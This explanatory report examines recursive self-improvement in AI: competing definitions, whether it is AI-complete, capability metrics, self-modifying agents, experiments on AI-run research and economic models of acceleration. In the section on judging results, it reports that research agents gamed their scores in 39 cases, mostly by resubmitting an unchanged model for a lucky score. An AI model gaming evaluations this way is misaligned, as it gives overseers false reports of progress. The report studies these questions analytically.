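# Recursive self-improvement: can progress toward it be charted, and is it AI-complete?

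## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "AI-complete" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce better AI systems, and the improvements raise the capacity for further improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed theoretical for about half a century, but it is now a practical matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies also aim to automate their research and development (R&D).

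That prospect raises two questions. The first is whether anyone could chart progress toward RSI with measurements, and so see it coming. The second is whether RSI is "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, a system that matches people across essentially all intellectual tasks. Both answers depend on what counts as RSI, which researchers disagree about.

### Three uses of one term

In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon realised they had to be clearer about what they meant. Does it count as RSI if AI speeds up the whole process but people still carry out some steps? Conitzer notes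 that this already seems true. Does it count if the AI does everything except supply its own hardware, or if it must wait for people to approve each step?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the same confusion in the literature. In the loosest usage, RSI is any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That would cover almost every technology since the dawn of humanity, since even a hammer can be used to forge a better hammer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term almost as broadly within AI, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

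*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term much more strictly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It adds, "We are not there yet." Other writers speak of RSI when the feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate, even if people still do some of the tasks.

So two observers can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. Ord thinks it began years ago, while Anthropic thinks it is still to come. If RSI requires acceleration, one has to measure whether each improvement speeds up the next, because knowing who writes the code isn't enough to tell. This report uses "RSI" in the sense given at the start, and uses the terms "full automation" and "acceleration" for the other two meanings.

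### From the ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good expected the machine to design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Good had no name for the loop. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, though Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement", listing the last two separately. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary self-improvement makes a system better at its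 task, while the recursive kind expands its capacity to improve.

The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives a good example of a system that falls short. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run fast. If an optimising compiler compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. Repeating the process brings no further speedup, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations. The essay likens this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

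Early writers pictured the seed AI as one program editing itself. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, still describes a general AI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. But the abilities of today's language models lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, so a better model usually comes from a new training run, which takes data, experiments and many chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore allows the loop to run through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the "self" in the name then refers only to the structure of the process, in which one system builds its successor. The LessWrong definition also requires the seed AI to be general from the outset, so it settles the question of AI-completeness by definition.

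### Feedback, automatability, acceleration, explosion

Because "recursive self-improvement" is so hard to define precisely, Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term and define four narrower ones. Each describes a situation that can exist without the next.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Chan and colleagues mention computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. This loop operated for decades even though the engineers remained indispensable and no machine could have taken over the research.

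*R&D automatability* means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might still employ the humans because of regulation or slow adoption, so automatability does not imply automation. Even if a laboratory automates all its research, its progress can slow. Suppose a laboratory staffed entirely by AI takes one year to double the efficiency of its systems, so that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each further doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are gone. With twice as many researchers doing three times as much work, the next doubling takes eighteen months, and the one after that takes twenty-seven.

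Progress accelerates instead if each doubling requires only 50% more research than the one before. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third less than seven. This is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress while human labour, training computation and other outside inputs stay fixed. AI companies have been buying more and more computing power, and progress that speeds up while their spending grows does not by itself meet this definition.

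The fourth term, *intelligence explosion*, means in this scheme that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration alone is not enough. If the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, each doubling is faster than the last. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, so capabilities are still finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months), infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Ord identifies a family of growth curves that grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

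Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Researchers who use such equations generally assume that some limit will apply first. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This could happen without anything becoming infinite, so evidence for it is not evidence for an explosion in the mathematical sense.

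### AI-complete

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. One example is whether a school can fit all its exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two at once. Checking a proposed timetable is easy, but finding one that works may take impractically long. A problem in NP is "NP-complete" if every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction.

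The AI researcher Fanya Montalvo applied the idea to her own field, and by 1987 Erik Mueller was using the term "AI-complete" in his doctoral thesis for problems where solving one would mean solving the rest. Informally, a problem is AI-complete if general AI could solve it and every other AI problem reduces to it.

Those are separate claims, and for RSI one is much harder to establish than the other. The easier claim is that general AI would be enough for RSI. A system that matches people at all intellectual work would match them at AI research too, and people have managed to build better AI systems. This claim is nearly true by definition, although it doesn't guarantee that the improvements would accelerate. The harder claim, which doesn't follow from the first, is that RSI needs general AI, so that any system able to keep building better successors would also provide a way to draft a contract,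 diagnose an illness or plan a bridge.

The analogy is imperfect because complexity theorists prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas AI researchers have mostly relied on judgement to call a problem AI-complete. Many AI problems are not defined exactly enough to prove anything about them. Researchers used to consider machine translation AI-complete, and language models now translate well. Translation may never have required general intelligence, or the models may have acquired a good deal of general ability in learning to translate. Their success alone does not show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty would remain if an AI system became good at AI research.

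### What it takes to chart a trajectory

Charting progress toward RSI requires a quantity to measure, a series of readings, and a meaningful threshold. Researchers have proposed several quantities, and the two most discussed are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, produces the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has skilled people do a collection of software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model on each task about eight times, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.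 The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, meaning that its odds of success are even on eight-hour tasks, and that its odds double whenever a task's length halves. Its odds are then two to one on four-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. The hours measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI can keep working. Anthropic's essay blurs this distinction when it reports how long a model "could work".

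The curve has just two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate. Improvement on long, hard tasks can flatten the fitted curve and so lower a model's 80% horizon.

The ECI is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because new models score close to 100% on old benchmarks and old models were never run on new ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, therefore combines benchmarks using a method from educational testing. Its statistical model assigns each AI system a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. An S-shaped curve relates a system's expected score to the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A fitting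 procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two systems with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other systems that share benchmarks with both. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 does not represent 50% more capability than a score of 100.

Both measures give a series of readings of some quantity, but neither has a threshold at which RSI begins. METR explains that converting a time horizon into a gain in research speed would also require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and coding by hand. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-amplifying improvement as starting when a gain in AI research ability adds enough to future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.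 In this model, that point can come at different levels of intelligence, depending on how quickly progress gets harder.

Whether RSI requires general ability affects which measures can track progress toward it. If it does, a system could hardly achieve RSI without a high score on a broad index such as the ECI. If it does not, the index could miss progress toward RSI. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which other valuable work requires. A system might become superb at making training runs cheaper while remaining mediocre at law, medicine and history, and an index that pools many subjects would then rise only a little. METR's software tasks are closer to AI research, but they test software work in general and might barely measure skill at choosing which experiment to run next. A broad index could also overstate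 progress toward RSI, because a model can gain points through knowledge of chemistry or case law that does nothing for AI research.

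## What would a system have to do to build a better successor?

A program that improves itself by overwriting its own code may be unable to restore the old version if the new one turns out worse, so it has to establish beforehand that the change will help. A research organisation that trains new models can instead build the successor alongside the old system, test it, and discard it if it is worse.

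### A program that waits for proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) precisely describes a program that rewrites itself. One part of a Gödel machine's initial program interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's memory also holds axioms, statements that the proofs may take for granted. They describe how each instruction changes the memory, what resources each action uses, what the designers assume about the environment, and the full text of the initial program. They also define a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

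The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. Write U(switch) for the expected utility of changing to the new program now, and U(stay) for the expected utility of carrying on with the old one. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

U(switch) > U(stay).

The proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search could find later, because continuing with the old program includes continuing the search, which might find an even better rewrite. So if the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite when waiting would have had a higher expected utility. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. A rewrite may replace the proof searcher too, so the proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the change makes possible.

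Some of these proofs may be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, it is clearly worthwhile, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility. But finding a proof can take enormously long. The searcher tries programs that generate proofs, giving each one computing time in proportion to a starting probability. If a program with probability P would find the proof in f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P steps. If each instruction is chosen from ten equally likely options, a program of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search could take 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The search counts as optimal in theory because the factor 1/P does not grow as problems get harder, but a factor that large could stop the machine from ever making its first rewrite.

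More computing power would not remove every obstacle. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine may have to pass over some improvements because it cannot prove that they help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that, for most changes to a real AI system, nobody can prove a benefit in advance. Even a seemingly helpful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, could confuse the agent if the tool suits a different setup.

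### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on experiments. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that prompts it and gives it tools, and it can edit that software. In each round, one version of the agent studies logs of its performance on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier versions, any of which can become the parent of a later one.

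After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits, the gains soon tapered off. The difference is some evidence of a recursive effect, because versions that were better at coding apparently also made better edits to the agent.

The loop was small, though, because the language model, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parents all stayed the same. Other systems loosen some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole line of descendants is. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining the language model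 to future work because of the computation it takes. An agent that never retrains its model is limited by what that model can do, and going further requires a training run, which involves most of the work of a research organisation.

### One round of AI development

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, in which ideas came fairly quickly and coding and debugging took much longer. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that by then agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments. Another thought that a productivity gain of 20% to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit.

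Building a successor also involves turning many separate findings into one new model. A full round then looks roughly like this:

| Step | Ability it needs | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Judging which problems are worth the effort | Knowledge of earlier results |
| Design an experiment | Working out what evidence would settle the question | Suitable data and a measure of success |
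| Write and debug the code | Software engineering | Access to the existing code |
| Run the experiment | Managing a budget and noticing failures | Chips and time |
| Judge the result | Telling a real effect from luck or error | Repeat runs and independent tests |
| Combine the gains | Foreseeing how changes interact and how they behave at scale | Larger trial runs |
| Train and check the successor | Managing a long training run and finding faults that nobody listed in advance | Very many chips, and tests that people can trust |

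### Choosing a question and designing an experiment

In most tests of AI agents as researchers, people choose the question, so the tests provide evidence only about the later steps, starting with experiment design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has drifted away from the data a model was built for. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and web access. The agents could not look up the answers because the findings were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

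The researchers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The experiments were much weaker. The agents tested their hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and dropped them after poor results, although such tests could easily miss a real effect. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the data-drift question, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

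Agents do far better when they can quickly get a score showing whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about thirty minutes on a single chip and was then scored on three to five benchmarks. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

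Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method outscored the best human proposal on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A fairer comparison in the same study started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need human help to find a promising method, although people had still decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

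### Writing, debugging and running the code

The evidence is strongest for engineering. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, typeset papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

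Anthropic tests each model it releases on a narrower engineering skill. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

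The comparison between models is informative because they all had the same task. But the factor of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and code that engineers have already tuned carefully would leave less. Anthropic warns against reading the factor as a real-world training speedup. The human figure covers only a few hours of work, so it does not show how far a person could get in a week.

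A system that runs experiments has to decide how to spend a limited budget, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did this badly. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model instead spent too quickly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, and had spent most of it before it began to scale up a candidate solution.

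### Judging the result

The original authors rejected both of the Opus 4.8 papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the data-drift paper a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data-drift paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and jumped to the conclusion that no useful signals existed.

In fifteen rounds of review, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the authors later made. The agents should have started again, but they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead. These reviews don't show how good the AI reviewer was, because neither paper deserved to pass.

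Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the run with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same failures, so a quirk of one model or its software probably doesn't explain them. A stronger model might do better, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

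Anthropic has more favourable evidence about research judgement. It took 129 moments from real working sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

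The rise suggests progress, although it rests on the verdicts of an AI judge. The 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If these two rates held for research in general, researchers' choices would have to leave such room for improvement about two-thirds of the time for the model to win half of all decisions.

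Judging results also involves telling an improvement from a lucky score. Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 methods their agents proposed and found cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A research system that accepted such scores would record progress that had not happened, and might then build on it.

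### Combining gains

A change that helps on its own can do harm when combined with others. Chen and colleagues note that correcting one fault in a model can make another worse, so they had 12 agents work on all ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and another 12 do the same in a model with 72 billion. After a week, the agents had reduced the ten faults together in both models. Sharing results probably helped. In a test on one fault, agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's findings and 17% when they could not, but each figure comes from a single run.

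Gains also have to carry over to larger models. The methods that worked on small models in this study kept working on models up to 4.7 times the size. Results transferred less well in an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and a group of agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Trials on small models would also miss some training methods that, according to one researcher Owen interviewed, work only at very large scale.

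### Training and checking the successor

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version.

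This experiment covered only a small part of building a model. Anthropic had already done the training that gave Opus 4.8 its abilities, and Sonnet 5 could supply only training data, not choose the training method. The aim was better behaviour, so the experiment does not show that Sonnet 5 could have made the model more capable. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same audit that measured its success.

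OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Because Luna is smaller, it is not a better successor to Sol. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the technical document that came with the release, does not mention Sol's contribution.

Someone or something then has to check the new model. Benchmarks can catch only the faults they cover, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to measure their work against when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone, agents and people could overlook the same systematic errors and become overconfident that the next system is safe.

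### Does the system have to understand itself?

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a requirement that applies to the whole process of building a successor. It begins with the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He suggested that each generation is simpler than the last below a critical level of complexity, and can be more complex above it. His design for a self-reproducing machine contained a description of the machine, which it followed to build its offspring and copied so that the offspring could also reproduce.

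Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that in AI, introspection takes the place of self-reproduction. By introspection they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own source code. With this theorem, they construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and modifies its code accordingly. The new program can then repeat the process. They conjecture that, within their formal model, only a system that starts with this architecture can sustain recursive self-modification. They see no evidence that today's language models meet this requirement, because the models seem to lack full access to their own weights and their reports about themselves are unreliable.

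They prove only that a finite, self-contained system that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a complete description of itself and a means of reading it. They acknowledge that this does not show the changes will be improvements. A quine, for example, is a short program that prints its own source code, so it can reproduce its complete description without improving anything.

Real AI development is not self-contained, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Sonnet 5 improved the behaviour of Opus 4.8 by choosing training data and checking the scores, without simulating either model in full. People have built better and better AI systems without a complete description of their own brains. If the "self" is taken to be the whole laboratory, then laboratories met the requirement long ago, since their code, data and training recipes describe their systems, and the requirement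 cannot explain what still prevents AI systems from doing the work alone.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite experiments in which self-improvement stalls after a few rounds, and in which models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. These results are good reasons to doubt a system that relies only on its own evaluation of its work. But outside tests can supply the missing feedback, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the results don't show that introspection is the remedy. A system that builds successors does have to identify which changes are likely to help, but it can learn this from experiments.

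### Steps that nobody has demonstrated

No AI system in these experiments decided what a laboratory should work on. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals, in both engineering and research. No agent combined changes to a model's design, data and training method into a full frontier training run either. The agents that corrected faults in small models could try about 150 methods and keep the best, but doing that with frontier training runs would be far too expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeated its loop many times, but it changed only the software around a fixed model. No AI system in the experiments trained a more capable model that then trained a better one.

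Some of these gaps may matter less than they seem. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested. But even incremental work requires recognising when an approach has failed, and their agents kept to their approaches through fifteen rounds of review without a single acceptance.

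## When would each improvement speed up the next?

If AI systems could do every step of building a successor, including the steps no system has yet demonstrated, progress would probably jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it can hire people. But progress might not keep getting faster. If the difficulty of finding better algorithms grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them, Good was wrong to write that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Economists have a standard way to compare these two rates.

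### Research that gets harder

Cunningham and colleagues start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which they use to track algorithmic efficiency, A. A doubles if new methods reach the same capability with half the training computation. Between 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and 2026, the time needed to train a language model to its level fell 700-fold, so A rose 700-fold by that measure.

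In Jones's model, the yearly improvement depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how far efficiency has already come:

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements, and it is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which has to rise if progress is to accelerate:

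growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. By the time A has quadrupled, its growth rate has halved. The rate would rise on its own only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one much easier. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that β is well above zero. Progress there stayed steady only because research effort kept growing.

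### Adding AI to the loop

The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues holds human labour and training computation fixed. In it, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces further algorithms.

Let q be the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%, and let p be the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. These effects multiply along the loop. A 1% rise in A therefore adds λ × p × q per cent to the yearly improvement, on top of the 1 − β per cent from the Jones model. The sum is the total elasticity, and progress accelerates if

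(1 − β) + λpq > 1.

With β at 0.5, the loop can lead to any of three regimes:

| Strength of the loop (λpq) | Total elasticity | Growth rate after A has risen 32-fold | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Half as high | Progress fizzles out |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | Twice as high | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Progress fizzles out in a laboratory without human researchers if the total elasticity is 0.8, but accelerates in a laboratory where people still do some of the work if the total elasticity is 1.2. The elasticities can also change as A grows, so an acceleration may be temporary.

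Moving 1 − β to the other side and dividing by β puts the condition in a form that is easier to measure:

(λ/β) × p × q > 1.

The return to research, λ/β, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency, A, eventually rises when research effort, L, rises by 1%. If A grows at a steady rate, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so the return equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

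### From 15% to 9%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. For effort, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

They measure capability with the ECI, although the loop depends only on skill at AI research. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling. If capability is defined as e^ECI, and better algorithms raise it as much as an equivalent increase in computation does, then q is about 6.5.

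There is almost no evidence for p, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for each ECI point to lead to another. They get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point would have to raise research effort by 15%. If a laboratory adopts a model that is one point better and its research effort rises by 15%, then with a return of 1, its algorithms end up about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That is worth 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

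The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, each point gained leads to 0.56 of another, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total of about 1.3 further points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the 16 points.

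### How firm is the 9%?

The 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate of their productivity. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Making people faster also speeds up only part of research, since experiments still need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to 3% per ECI point.

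But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the last four points would then have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think p is rising, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

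Another way to estimate p is to ask how many extra AI researchers a better model is worth. Research on the trade-off between training a model longer and running it more implies that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If a company spends efficiently, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. So even if one ECI point is worth 30% more copies, the company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers before that point raised total effort by 15%. No laboratory publishes this share, but it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

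The verdict also depends on the return to research:

| Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Points gained per point if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | The same if twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

With a return of 2, the fourfold figure would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Such a return is within the range of published estimates. Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency across the whole development process, including the stages after the main training run, improves tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, that gives a return of about 2.1. But if research effort is now growing ninefold a year because of the rapid growth in AI labour, a tripling of efficiency gives a return of only 0.5.

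The calculation also treats AI effort as equivalent to human effort, which an experiment by METR gives reason to doubt. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run. Two of the economists who did the calibration describe it in a note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

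### Acceleration on fixed hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already argued that the loop could accelerate without new chips. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years.

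Research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, which determines how many copies the chips can run. This makes p × q equal to 1, so whether doublings speed up depends only on the return to research, which Eth and Davidson call r. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even in the slower case, efficiency would improve 30-fold in a little under a year.

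Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out some gains, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

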